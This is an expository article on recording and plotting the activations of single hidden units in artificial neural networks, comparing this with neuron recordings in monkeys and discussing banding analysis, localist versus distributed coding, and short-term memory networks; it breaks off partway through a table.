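# Recording single hidden units in artificial neural networks

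## How the activity of one hidden unit is recorded and plotted

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple computing elements joined by weighted connections. Some elements take in the input, such as the letters of a word or the pixels of a photograph, and others produce the output. The elements in between are called hidden units, or artificial neurons.

Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each hidden unit does. The training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network gives the right answers, but the resulting weights come with no explanation of how they produce those answers. Mozer and Smolensky (1989) remarked that when you open up a network, as with a brain, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* (Dawson and Medler, 1996) quotes this line at the start of an attempt to look inside a network.

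Single-unit recording in a trained network resembles an old practice in neuroscience, in which a physiologist places an electrode beside one brain cell, shows the animal many things and notes which of them make the cell fire. In a network, a researcher picks one hidden unit, presents many inputs and records the unit's output for each. In both brains and networks, researchers sometimes find a unit that responds to one kind of thing and hardly anything else, but it is hard to say what this selectivity reveals about the unit's role.

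### What a hidden unit computes

A hidden unit takes in several numbers and puts out one, as Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains. The incoming numbers are the outputs of the previous layer of the network. The unit multiplies each of them by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. It then passes the total through an activation function:

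a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and f is the activation function. The result, a, is the unit's activation. The total inside the brackets is called the net input, written z below. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* lists two common choices for f. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any net input to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear function, max(0, z), changes negative net inputs to 0 and keeps positive ones the same.

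Suppose a sigmoid unit has weights 3, −2 and 1 and a bias of −1. If its inputs are 1, 0.5 and 0, the net input is 3 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the activation is about 0.73. If they are 0, 1 and 0, the net input is −3 and the activation drops to about 0.05. We say the unit responds to the first set of inputs and hardly at all to the second, meaning only that its activation is high for the first and near zero for the second.

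### A table with a row for each input and a column for each unit

The researcher freezes the trained weights, presents every pattern again and records the activation of every hidden unit. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, likens this step to single-cell recording in natural nervous systems; Dawson and Medler call it wiretapping. The activations form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Dawson and Medler's network had four hidden units and had learned to sort 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms into edible and inedible, so its table has 32,496 entries. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, recorded 200 hidden units for 1,000 words, for a total of 200,000 entries.

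A much smaller, invented table is enough to show how to read one. Four inputs go into a network with three hidden units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| pear | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| hammer | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| saw | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Each column is the recording of one unit. Unit 1 is highly active for apple and nearly inactive for everything else. It is selective because its activation distinguishes one item from all the others. Each row is the response of the whole population of units to one input. If a unit counts as active when its activation exceeds 0.5, apple activates one of the three units and pear activates two. The response to apple is therefore sparser, meaning that a smaller share of the units is active.

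These two properties are easy to conflate, and Bowers and colleagues blame this for a number of confusions in the field. The rows for apple and hammer are equally sparse, with one active unit each, but the unit active for apple responds only to apple, while the unit active for hammer responds just as readily to pear. Sparseness can also change while selectivity stays the same. If we add ten units whose columns are copies of unit 1's, apple activates eleven of the thirteen units. The response is no longer sparse, but each of those eleven units is as selective as unit 1 was in the original network.

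Unit 1 is also a localist unit, because its activation for apple is clearly separate from its activations for everything else. A unit can also be localist for a category. Unit 3 would have been localist for tools if it had been active for hammer and saw but for neither fruit. A brain cell that responds this way is usually called a grandmother cell, after the idea of a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother.

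Pear, hammer and saw each have no dedicated unit. An observer who sees only that unit 3 is active cannot tell whether the input was pear or hammer without checking unit 2. This is a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over several units and each unit helps code several items. In *Sparse coding*, Foldiak and Endres (2008) compare the localist alternative to a computer keyboard, where each key stands for one character.

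Three units that are either on or off can represent at most three items if each item needs its own unit, but they can form 2³ = 8 different patterns, and the gap grows exponentially as units are added. Overlapping patterns also let a network apply what it has learned about one item to similar ones. Foldiak and Endres consider the lack of this generalization a serious weakness of purely local codes. However, overlapping patterns can become ambiguous when combined, a problem called the superposition catastrophe. If hammer and saw are presented together and their patterns add, units 2 and 3 both become active, which is the same pattern as pear.

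For units that are simply on or off, the two averages must be equal. Five of the twelve entries in the table are active, so the average share of active entries is 5/12 over either rows or columns. With graded activations and other measures, the two averages can differ, as they do in the brain. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, built a table of this kind from the responses of 674 cells in two monkeys to 806 photographs. They measured the kurtosis of each row and column, which is high when most values cluster together and a few lie far out. Kurtosis was higher for the rows than for the columns, whereas an earlier, smaller study had found no difference. Lehky and colleagues attributed the difference they found mainly to some cells varying their firing over a much wider range than others, so that a row,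 which mixes all the cells, contains more extreme values than a typical column.

Unit 1 is localist for apple among these four inputs, but a fifth input, such as plum, might activate it just as strongly. Even a complete table also doesn't show whether the output elements use unit 1. Neuroscientists ran into this limit first. They have found that the activity profiles of individual neurons are often not enough to explain how the system computes, according to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024).

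### From a column to a jitterplot

A column of four numbers needs no plot. A column of 8,124 does, and the usual one is the jitterplot, or jittered density plot, which Berkeley and four colleagues introduced for hidden units in 1995. Each dot is one input. Its horizontal position is the unit's activation for that input. Its vertical position is arbitrary, and serves only to keep dots with similar activations from landing on top of one another. Here is unit 2 from the table, with initials in place of dots:

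```
|    h                                  s
|  a                                         p
+---------+---------+---------+---------+---------+
0        0.2       0.4       0.6       0.8       1.0
```

The important feature is the wide gap in the middle, which divides the inputs into two clusters, or bands. It doesn't matter that hammer sits higher than apple. *Banding Analysis*, a description of the procedure, has the analyst pick out the bands by eye and reports "roughly 5" in its own example, so the method involves some judgement from the start. If the dots spread from one end to the other without clear gaps, there are no bands.

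To interpret a band, one has to look up its inputs in the table and check what they have in common. The plot of unit 2 looks as tidy as a plot of unit 1 would, yet its right-hand band contains both a pear and a saw. Sometimes the inputs in a band share a single obvious property, sometimes they meet a long list of conditions, and sometimes they have nothing in common.

The activation function also affects the plot. Dawson and Medler report that distinct bands were typical of units with a bell-shaped activation function, which respond most strongly to net inputs near one particular value, but not of standard sigmoid units. A sigmoid can also hide differences. For example, it turns net inputs of 5 and 10 into 0.993 and 0.99995, which are too close to tell apart on a plot. Gunay (2000), in *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, notes that one can plot the net input instead. He also offers a histogram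 as an alternative, which counts how many inputs fall into each slice of the range. A histogram is easier to read, but it doesn't show individual inputs as dots that can be labeled.

Bowers and colleagues used the vertical axis, which still did not represent activation, to separate familiar words from novel ones. They plotted familiar words, those from the training set, as dark crosses in one block and novel words as light crosses in another, with each block in alphabetical order. Readers could then see at once whether a band contained both kinds of word.

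### Recording a brain cell

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, corresponds to a unit's activation in an artificial network. In 1969, Charles Gross, Carlos Eduardo Rocha-Miranda and David Bender first described the cell that best shows how single neurons are recorded and how those recordings can go wrong. The cell was in a macaque monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region on the lower side of the brain that the monkey needs for learning to tell objects apart by sight.

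Three years later, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender gave a fuller account in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*. They advanced a fine metal electrode, coated in glass except at the tip, into the cortex of an anaesthetised monkey that faced a screen. An amplifier fed the signal to an oscilloscope and a loudspeaker. They studied a signal only if its pulses kept a constant size and shape, which indicated that a single neuron produced them. Then they moved slits of light, edges and cardboard shapes across the screen while listening to the pulses over the loudspeaker.

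One day the team found a cell that did not respond to any of their light stimuli. Someone waved a hand in front of the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. The team spent the next twelve hours testing it with paper cutouts. When they ranked the shapes by the strength of the response, the order matched how similar the experimenters judged each shape to be to the shadow of a monkey's hand. No simple physical property accounted for it. Fingers pointing upward or sideways worked well, but fingers pointing down, which is not how a monkey usually sees its own hand, had very little effect.

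Gross recalls in his autobiography that the draft of the 1969 article did not mention the hand cell until Hans-Lukas Teuber, his former mentor, urged him to include it. He writes that nobody published an attempt to confirm or refute the work for the next twelve years, and he suspects that one reason was the team's sparing use of quantitative methods and objective data collection. A later survey by the same laboratory, led by Desimone (1984), again found cells selective for hands and for faces, and these cells stayed selective when the stimulus changed in size or position.

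The cell's selectivity was therefore real, but it is less clear that the cell stood for hands in the way that unit 1 stands for apple. The cutouts drove it to many different degrees, from not at all to the maximum, so a jitterplot of such a cell might well show a continuous spread of activations rather than the gap expected of a localist unit. Gross rejects the grandmother-cell interpretation for this part of the brain. The face cells there respond in varying degrees to many faces and never to just one, and he concludes that the coding lies in the pattern of activity across a set of cells. He allows that some cells in human patients, such as the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron", come closer to being grandmother cells.

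### Practical differences between the two kinds of recording

The procedures are alike enough for the comparison to be useful, but the researcher's access is very different:

| | Bowers and colleagues (network) | Gross and colleagues (monkeys) | Lehky and colleagues (monkeys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | all 200 hidden units | 263 cells in 17 animals | 674 cells in 2 animals |
| Inputs | all 1,000 possible words | slits, cutouts and objects, varying from cell to cell | the same 806 photographs for every cell |
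| Presentations per input | one is enough | varied, often ten sweeps of a slit | about ten |
| Units that never respond | in the table like any other | undercounted | missed if silent as the electrode passed |

Experimenters repeat each stimulus because a neuron's response is noisy, whereas an ordinary trained network with frozen weights and the same starting state gives the same activation for the same word every time. Lehky and colleagues showed each image for about a tenth of a second, counted spikes in a window of 140 milliseconds and averaged over the repeats. Even then, they could not resolve any response weaker than one spike in ten presentations, or 0.7 spikes per second. They tested each cell with 1,271 images on average (806 of which were common to all the cells), so the display time alone came to some twenty minutes, during which the electrode had to keep recording from the same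 neuron.

A neuron's response to the same stimulus may also change during recording. Most of the cells that Gross and colleagues studied responded less and less when the same stimulus was repeated within five seconds. When the animal's brain waves slowed, the cells responded weakly or not at all, and the team had to rouse the animal with sounds, touches or smells. A missing response can therefore mean that the stimulus was wrong for the cell or only that the animal was drowsy, whereas an output of 0 from a hidden unit doesn't have this ambiguity.

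The sample of recorded cells can also be biased. Gross and colleagues found that visual stimuli changed the firing of more than 80 percent of their neurons, but warned that this figure was probably too high. Showing that a cell responds takes less time than establishing that it does not, and they sometimes lost a cell or moved on before they could call it unresponsive. Lehky and colleagues avoided part of this bias by keeping every cell that stayed isolated, whatever it responded to. They still had to find each cell first, and an electrode can miss a neuron that stays silent until the one right picture appears. They expected such cells to be few because the distribution of selectivity in their data showed no sign of rising again at the extreme end, which is a reasonable inference, though it concerns cells that nobody recorded.

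The network's advantage is smaller when it comes to inputs. Bowers and colleagues could present every possible word because their vocabulary had only 1,000 of them. Nobody can present every possible photograph, so a researcher studying a large image classifier again has to choose a sample. The *activation atlas*, a map of what one such network has learned, uses millions of activations but still depends on which images went in. Gross and colleagues called their own stimuli "impoverished", and they would have dismissed their most interesting cell as unresponsive if nobody had waved a hand.

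Lehky and colleagues tried to estimate how much a limited set of stimuli distorts the result by examining how quickly responses become rarer as they get stronger. Along a column, which holds one cell's responses to all the photographs, strong responses become rare quickly. This suggests that more photographs would seldom have revealed a far stronger response from a cell already in the sample. The decline is slower along a row, which holds all the cells' responses to one photograph, so recording more cells would probably have turned up some that responded much more strongly to it. If that is right, the study was limited more by its shortage of cells than by its shortage of pictures, and a researcher with a trained network has no such shortage of units.

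## A logic network whose hidden units fall into bands

Berkeley, Dawson, Medler and colleagues (1995) first plotted hidden units this way in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. They trained a network with ten hidden units to judge simple logical arguments, then recorded every unit's activation for every argument in the training set. The plots showed marked bands, and the team could say what the inputs in almost every band had in common. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, counts this as psychology's first single-unit recording of artificial neural networks.

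The study shows in unusual detail what a particular activation of a unit indicates about the input. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the network uses the activation in the same way, and two members of the team later disagreed about this in print.

### The arguments and the network

The philosopher William Bechtel and the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen had devised the problem set in 1991. Each of its 576 problems is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. The first premise joins two letters with one of three connectives, and the second premise and the conclusion each contain one letter. There are four letters to choose from, and any of them may be negated. The network had to report which type of argument it was given and whether the argument was valid. Berkeley gives these examples of valid ones:

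| Type | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B | A | B |
| Modus tollens | If A then C | not C | not A |
| Alternative syllogism | D or A | not D | A |
| Disjunctive syllogism | not both C and D | C | not D |

The last two types also have a second version, in which the second premise uses the second letter of the first premise instead of its first letter.

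The network had 14 input units, each set to 0 or 1, and three output units. Two of the inputs encoded the connective, with 0 1 for "or", 1 1 for "if … then" and 1 0 for "not both". The other twelve are exactly enough for three inputs at each of the four letter positions, two to name the letter and one to mark negation.

### Value units

The hidden units were value units, a type that Michael Dawson and Don Schopflocher had introduced in 1992. Their activation function is a Gaussian, or bell curve:

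a = exp(−πz²)

A value unit's activation is 1 when its net input z is 0. It falls to 0.5 when z is ±0.47, to 0.04 when z is ±1, and to almost nothing beyond that. Unlike a sigmoid unit, whose activation keeps rising with its net input, a value unit is active only when its net input lies in a narrow window. The bias determines where that window is.

This lets a single value unit make comparisons that a single sigmoid unit can't. Suppose two binary inputs arrive with weights 1 and −1, and the bias is 0. When both inputs are off or both are on, the net input is 0 and the activation is 1. When they differ, the net input is 1 or −1 and the activation drops to 0.04. A sigmoid unit can't respond strongly to both equal cases and weakly to both unequal ones, because switching on a given input always moves its activation in the same direction, whatever the other input is. Berkeley mentions evidence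 that networks of value units learn faster and generalize better under certain conditions. The team also needed value units because it had designed its method for them.

### Definite features

After training, recording, plotting and picking out the bands, the fifth and last step of the method is to look for definite features, which are properties shared by every input in a band. There are two kinds:

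- A unary definite feature is an input bit that has the same value for every pattern in the band.
- A binary definite feature is a pair of input bits that are perfectly correlated within the band, so that they are always equal or always opposite.

Simple statistics are enough to find both unary and binary features. The software that Gunay (2000) describes lists the mean of each input over the band and the correlation of every pair of inputs. A mean of exactly 0 or 1 marks a unary feature, and a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 marks a binary one. With two bits per letter, "the conclusion repeats the first letter" appears as two binary features, one for each bit.

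Even a band of only a dozen inputs is unlikely to acquire several unary features by chance, because twelve patterns drawn at random would all agree on an evenly split bit only about once in 2,000 draws. With four or five inputs, chance agreement becomes common, so unary features in such small bands are more suspect.

The definitions also leave out a lot. A band might contain exactly those patterns in which an odd number of three particular bits are on. None of the three bits would be constant and no two of them would be correlated, so the analyst would find no definite features. The same can happen when a band's inputs satisfy either one condition or another. The inputs in a band with no definite features therefore share nothing of these two kinds, but they may still share something more complicated.

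Picking out the bands by hand also becomes impractical in a large network, so Gunay (2000), in *k-Means Clustering Analysis*, recommends an automatic procedure. It groups inputs that produce similar activations across all the hidden units at once, but does not examine each unit separately.

### A unit with a simple interpretation and one without

Hidden unit 8 has three clearly separated bands of equal size:

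| Band | Patterns | Mean activation | Connective inputs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1 1 | if … then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1 0 | not both |

All 576 problems fall into the three bands, so the unit's activation indicates the connective in every problem, whatever the letters, the negations or the validity of the argument. Berkeley calls the unit a connective detector.

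A physiologist looking only for vigorous responses would call unit 8 a "not both" detector, because it is strongly active for "not both" and nearly silent for the other connectives. Only the full plot shows that its weak activations separate "or" (0.03) from "if … then" (0.11). Even this small difference could change an output unit's response. If unit 8 fed an output unit through a weight of 5, a value invented for illustration, changing the connective from "or" to "if … then" would raise the output unit's net input by 0.4. For a value unit at its peak, that is enough to reduce the activation from 1 to about 0.6. The bands alone don't reveal the real weight.

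Unit 8 was not typical. In unit 3, 456 of the problems fall into a band at an activation of 0.00 that has no definite features. Berkeley reports that such bands were common near zero, and the team concluded that they held the inputs that a unit's other bands were not sensitive to. The Gaussian function easily produces such a band because any net input more than about 1.2 from the peak, on either side, gives an activation below 0.01, so very different inputs can fall into the same band.

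The other two bands of unit 3 are more informative. In the 86 problems in band C, at 0.99, the second premise repeats the second letter of the first premise, and the conclusion repeats the first letter. This is the layout of modus tollens, which runs from the second letter back to the first. The 12 problems in band B, at 0.81, have the same layout, but in all of them the connective is "or", the first letter is negated, and neither the second premise nor the conclusion is negated. (The three printed counts add up to 554, which leaves 22 problems unaccounted for.) No short label like "connective detector" fits a unit of this kind, because its bands indicate different things.

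### A combination of bands for modus ponens

Every valid modus ponens problem put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands: band B for units 2, 7 and 8, and band A for the other seven. No single band that Berkeley describes stands for modus ponens. Unit 8's band B indicates that the connective is "if … then", and other bands indicate the relations between the letters. The output units receive only the ten hidden activations, so if the bands are narrow, problems with the same combination give them nearly the same input. Problems that need different answers must therefore differ in at least one band.

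Pooling the definite features of these bands gives what Berkeley calls the network's rule for modus ponens. It has four conditions:

1. The connective is "if … then".
2. The second premise has the same letter as the first position of the first premise.
3. These two letters are both negated or both unnegated.
4. The conclusion has the same letter as the second position of the first premise.

The textbook rule has a fifth condition, that the letters in condition 4 also agree in negation. Berkeley explains that the network did not need this condition because the training set was restricted. Presumably no training problem met the other four conditions but broke the fifth.

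The argument "If A then B; A; therefore not B" is invalid, but it meets all four conditions of the network's rule. If the network's answer depends only on these conditions, it would accept this argument as a valid modus ponens. The recordings don't show whether it would, since they cover only the problems used in training.

### The mushroom network

Dawson and Medler applied the same analysis to their mushroom network. The descriptions came from a set that Jeffrey Schlimmer compiled in 1987, covering 23 species with 21 features each. A species could appear many times, because it might grow in several habitats or have more than one possible odour. Of the 8,124 descriptions, 4,208 were of edible mushrooms and the rest were of mushrooms that were poisonous or of unknown edibility. The hidden units and the single output unit were all value units, and the network classified every description correctly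 after 108 passes through the set.

All four hidden units had distinct bands, and four combinations of bands covered all the edible mushrooms:

| Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Edible mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 4,064 |
| C | A | H | A | 48 |
| D | A | J | A | 48 |
| D | A | K | A | 48 |

In the first combination, which accounts for 96.58 percent of the edible mushrooms, four units are hardly active. Three of the units mostly respond to signs of poison. Unit 1, for example, is active for foul-smelling mushrooms, and the higher bands of unit 3 contain only inedible ones. A mushroom that activates none of the units counts as edible.

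The other 144 edible mushrooms activate unit 2, so the network has to identify them differently. This unit's high bands group related mushrooms, some edible and some not. Band K, for instance, contains mushrooms that smell foul or musty as well as some that smell of almond or anise. Unit 0 resolves the ambiguity because it is active for a class of edible mushrooms, including those with an almond or anise odour. Activity in both units therefore identifies the edible members of the group, which Dawson and Medler compare to a logical AND.

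The network only had to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, yet no single unit has a band that contains all the edible mushrooms and nothing else. Dawson and Medler fixed every bias at 0, so a hidden unit reached its peak activity only when its weighted inputs cancelled out. An unfamiliar poisonous mushroom whose features did not cancel would leave the units inactive, and the network would probably classify it as edible.

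The mushroom bands also show how definite features can mislead. The description of unit 2's band H runs to several lines and covers gills, stalk, veil, ring, odour, spores and habitat. The data contain only 23 species, so if a band holds a few related ones, its description will include whatever they have in common, whether or not the unit's activation depends on it. Free gills and a white veil appear in the descriptions of both band H, which includes edible mushrooms, and unit 3's bands of inedible ones, so these two features can't be what separates edible from inedible. Definite features describe the inputs in a band, but finding out which of them the unit responds to would require examining the weights or changing one feature at a time.

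### How much of the banding comes from the Gaussian function

Binary inputs partly explain the bands. When every input is 0 or 1, the net input can take only certain values, whereas continuous inputs could fill the gaps between bands. But 576 different problems could still produce 576 different net inputs, and unit 8 has only three bands. Training must have made its activation depend very little on the twelve inputs that encode the letters and negations.

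Invented weights help separate this effect from that of the activation function. Suppose only the two connective inputs affect unit 8, with weights of 1.9 and 1.09, and its bias is −2.15. The net inputs for "or", "if … then" and "not both" are then −1.06, 0.84 and −0.25. The Gaussian function turns these into 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82, which match the recorded means. A sigmoid function would turn them into 0.26, 0.70 and 0.44. There would still be three bands, but they would span a narrower range and be in a different order.

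In this example, the net inputs for "or" and "if … then" are far apart, on opposite sides of the Gaussian's peak, but the Gaussian puts their two bands side by side. Plotting the net input instead of the activation, an option in Gunay's software, would show the distance between them.

The activation function may matter more during training, because it affects which weights will solve the task. Many of the logic problems depend on whether two letters are the same. A value unit can make that comparison alone if its weights cancel for matching letters. The comparison takes several sigmoid units, so each is likely to carry a part of the answer that means little by itself. This may explain why the 1995 team found bands typical of value units and not of standard sigmoid units. Bowers describes the same finding by saying that the networks learned some localist units when they contained Gaussian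 units, but that the team observed none when they contained sigmoid units.

The contrast is less absolute than it first appeared. Bowers and his colleagues later found localist sigmoid units in networks trained to recall sequences of items, so the task matters as well as the activation function. Berkeley's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2004 article with Gunay on banding analysis with trained networks of sigmoid units. In 2000, the two had already called value units "a flawed foray into non-monotonicity" in the title of a conference paper with Anthony Maida.

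### Whether a band is a symbol

The logic network became part of a wider dispute about cognition. On the classical view, thinking means manipulating symbols according to rules, as a conventional computer program does. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that neural networks work at a lower, subsymbolic level. Where a classical theory would represent a concept by one symbol, a network represents it by the activity of many units. These activities, the subsymbols, take part in numerical computation rather than the discrete operations of a symbolic program.

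Berkeley thought the recordings allowed him to look at subsymbols directly. Each dot in a jitterplot is a subsymbol by Smolensky's definition, since it is the activity of one unit. But each dot in the plot of unit 8 also denotes a particular connective, so it is a symbol too by the standard of Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1993 that "we call patterns symbols when they can designate or denote". Berkeley acknowledged that the dots fail a stricter test from David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who also required symbols to have combinatorial power. He still concluded that there was a prima facie case for regarding such networks as symbolic systems.

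Much of this claim's appeal comes from how close the network's rule for modus ponens is to the textbook version. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997), in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations of classical theories*, likewise held that the inside of a network can look very classical. Bechtel himself had warned in 1994 that a search for equivalents of symbolic operations "could keep us from noticing what is most worth seeing" (quoted in *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, a chapter of a later book by Dawson).

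Dawson came to reject Berkeley's conclusion. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, objected that Berkeley had considered only what the bands stand for, not how the network combines them. They also thought the logic network was a poor guide, because bands with such simple meanings are rare in other networks of value units.

Their own example was a network that answered questions about family relationships, adapted from one Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. The input was a person and a relationship, such as Victoria and father, and the output was the relative's name. There were six families with identical trees and 52 questions about each, or 312 in all. The network had 21 inputs, six hidden units and nine output units. Hidden units 0 and 4 dealt with the family, and the other four dealt with the position in the tree.

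When the question is who Victoria's father is, those four units fall into these bands:

| Band | Questions in the band | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, band A | 156 | the relationship is neither aunt nor uncle |
| Unit 2, band B | 12 | they ask for the mother or father of the person in Victoria's position |
| Unit 3, band D | 36 | they ask for a spouse or parent of certain people |
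| Unit 5, band A | 156 | the relative is male |

Victoria's father is the only person in the tree who fits all four bands, though no single band identifies him. This is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of things and the overlap between units is precise. If the question is about Victoria's mother instead, only unit 5 moves to a different band, and the overlap becomes the mother. The example is somewhat less distributed than it looks, since the bands of units 2 and 5 alone are enough to single out the father.

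Piercey and Dawson's argument is stronger for the two family units, because these have the kind of local meaning that Berkeley emphasized. Unit 0 has six bands, one for each family, so a researcher with the table can identify the family from this unit alone. Piercey and Dawson maintain that the network cannot identify the family from unit 0 alone, and that its full representation of the family is the combination of units 0 and 4.

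The codes they used make it possible to check part of this. Three output units must reproduce the family's three-bit code. If the bands' letters run from low activation to high, as they do in the logic network's units 3 and 8, the order is as follows:

| Band of unit 0 | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Code | 011 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 110 | 100 |
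| Middle bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The middle bit alternates from one band to the next, so its output unit would have to be active for bands A, C and E and inactive for B, D and F. The output unit is a value unit with a single peak, so it can switch on and off only once as unit 0's activation increases. A person can read the middle bit from unit 0's activation alone, but the output unit also needs a signal from another hidden unit.

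This undermines the inference from "the band denotes a family" to "the band serves as a symbol for that family in the network". It doesn't quite refute Berkeley, whose claim depended on a broad definition of "symbol" like Vera and Simon's. Piercey and Dawson reject that definition because it concerns only content. They think a symbol must also take part in symbolic operations, as a word does when it becomes part of a sentence, and that output units perform no such operation when they add up weighted activations. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "symbol" means, but what the output units can do with a band is an empirical question.

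Lesions are one way to investigate this. Piercey and Dawson predicted that without unit 0, the activity of unit 4 would not produce the right output for family 5, even though unit 4 has a band for that family alone. In 2001 they published lesion studies, which they took as evidence against Berkeley's conclusion. Berkeley repeated the lesions and replied in 2006 that the effects were an artefact of the threshold function Piercey and Dawson had chosen. With a threshold function much closer to the one in the original studies, the significant effects disappeared.

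## A short-term memory network tested on familiar and novel words

Berkeley and his colleagues recorded their logic network only on problems from its training set, but Bowers and colleagues recorded a network on both old and new inputs. They trained it to remember short lists of words drawn from a set of 30 or 300, then recorded its hidden units for all 1,000 words that its inputs could spell.

After one kind of training, many units had two clear bands. Both bands contained familiar and novel words, and they differed by a single letter. The same training enabled the network to recall novel words. Bowers and colleagues think these results are connected, and that localist units help a network generalize when it must hold several items at once. The evidence for the bands is much stronger than the evidence for this connection.

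### How a blend of two words becomes ambiguous

Short-term memory often has to hold several items at the same time, which is difficult with a distributed representation. Suppose a word activates one unit for each of its letters. This code is localist for letters but distributed for words. When two words are active together, their patterns add:

| | b | c | a | o | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
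| bat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **bat + cop** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **bop + cat** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two blends are identical. Cap with bot and cot with bap would also produce the same blend, so an observer who sees only the blend can't tell which of the four pairs produced it. This is the superposition catastrophe, and it gets worse quickly as lists grow. If six words share no letters, there are 720 ways to match their vowels to their first consonants and another 720 ways to add the last consonants, so the same letters could form 518,400 different sets of six words.

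The idea goes back at least to Frank Rosenblatt. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) retells his 1961 example, in which he imagined four hidden units. One responds to triangles, one to squares, one to shapes in the upper part of the visual field and one to shapes in the lower part. If all four are active, there must be a triangle and a square, but it is impossible to tell which is on top.

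Each of Rosenblatt's units is perfectly selective for its own feature, but the blend is still ambiguous. Selective units remove the ambiguity only when they are selective for the items that must be kept distinct. The University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014) gives an example of this. If one unit codes for the word RACHEL, another for MONICA and a third for JOEY, all three can be active without confusion.

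The word "superposition" also has a newer, separate meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use it for a network that represents more features than it has neurons.

### A list stored in one set of hidden units

Despite this problem, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut built a network that stores a list as a blend. In *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006), they modelled immediate serial recall, a classic test in which a person repeats a short list in order. Other models of the time temporarily linked each item to a separate representation of its context, such as its place in the list. Their network instead kept the whole list in the activations of its hidden units.

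The network is recurrent, which means that the hidden units receive their own previous activations as additional inputs. In its simplest form, a recurrent layer computes

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the input and hₜ is the set of hidden activations at step t. W holds the weights from the input units to the hidden units, U holds the weights among the hidden units, b holds the biases and f is the activation function. After the first letter, the hidden activations depend on that letter alone. The second letter arrives while the first pattern is still feeding back, so the new activations depend on both. After the last letter, a special input unit signals recall, and the network has to produce the letters one by one from what remains in the hidden layer.

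The network had 200 hidden units, 27 input units and 27 output units. In both the input and output layers, 26 units stood for the letters of the alphabet. The remaining input unit gave the recall cue, and the remaining output unit marked the end of the list.

The model reproduced many known features of human recall. Botvinick and Plaut acknowledged that its blends could be ambiguous, but argued that the network learned to resolve them with a bias towards the sequences most likely given its training. If bat and cop are training words but bop and cat are not, the blend in the table above most probably came from bat and cop. For words, this is a lexical bias, a tendency to recall a familiar word over a novel one that fits the blend equally well.

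The drawback is that a novel word is never the most likely answer. People remember familiar words better than novel ones, but they can easily repeat a pair of invented words such as "blip, blap". Bowers argued in 2002 that distributed blends make this hard to explain, because nothing in the blend indicates that it came from two invented words.

In 2009 Bowers, Markus Damian and Colin Davis published a critique, *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models*. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the psychological tradition of modelling with such networks.) Most models of short-term memory represent a letter the same way wherever it occurs and represent order separately. Botvinick and Plaut's network represents letter and order together. According to a later summary by Bowers and colleagues, the critics gave each letter a pattern of five active units and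 trained the network on 25 or 26 letters. The network recalled lists of familiar letters but usually failed to recall even a single novel letter.

Botvinick and Plaut replied by training a network on 999 of 1,000 possible syllables, and it recalled the missing one. The critics then found that training on 500 of 600 syllables also worked. The failed and successful networks differed most obviously in the number of training items, but nobody had yet checked whether the successful ones used distributed or localist representations.

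### Units for whole words and for letters

Bowers, Ivan Vankov, Damian and Davis first recorded the hidden units of a related network in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They removed the need to remember order. Each word had its own output unit, and the network received a list of words one at a time, then had to activate the output units for all of them at once. List length controlled the amount of superposition, or blending, from none for one word to a great deal for seven.

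Martin reports that networks with a vocabulary of 30 words reached 100 percent accuracy at every list length, and that the number of units selective for a single word increased with list length. For the hardest combination, seven-word lists with overlapping input patterns, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a selective unit. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, shows one unit from the study, number 89, that responded selectively to the word "cot".

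With 300 words and only 200 hidden units, the network couldn't give every word its own unit, and no word units appeared. It developed units for single letters instead:

| Words in each training list | Accuracy | Average number of letter units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
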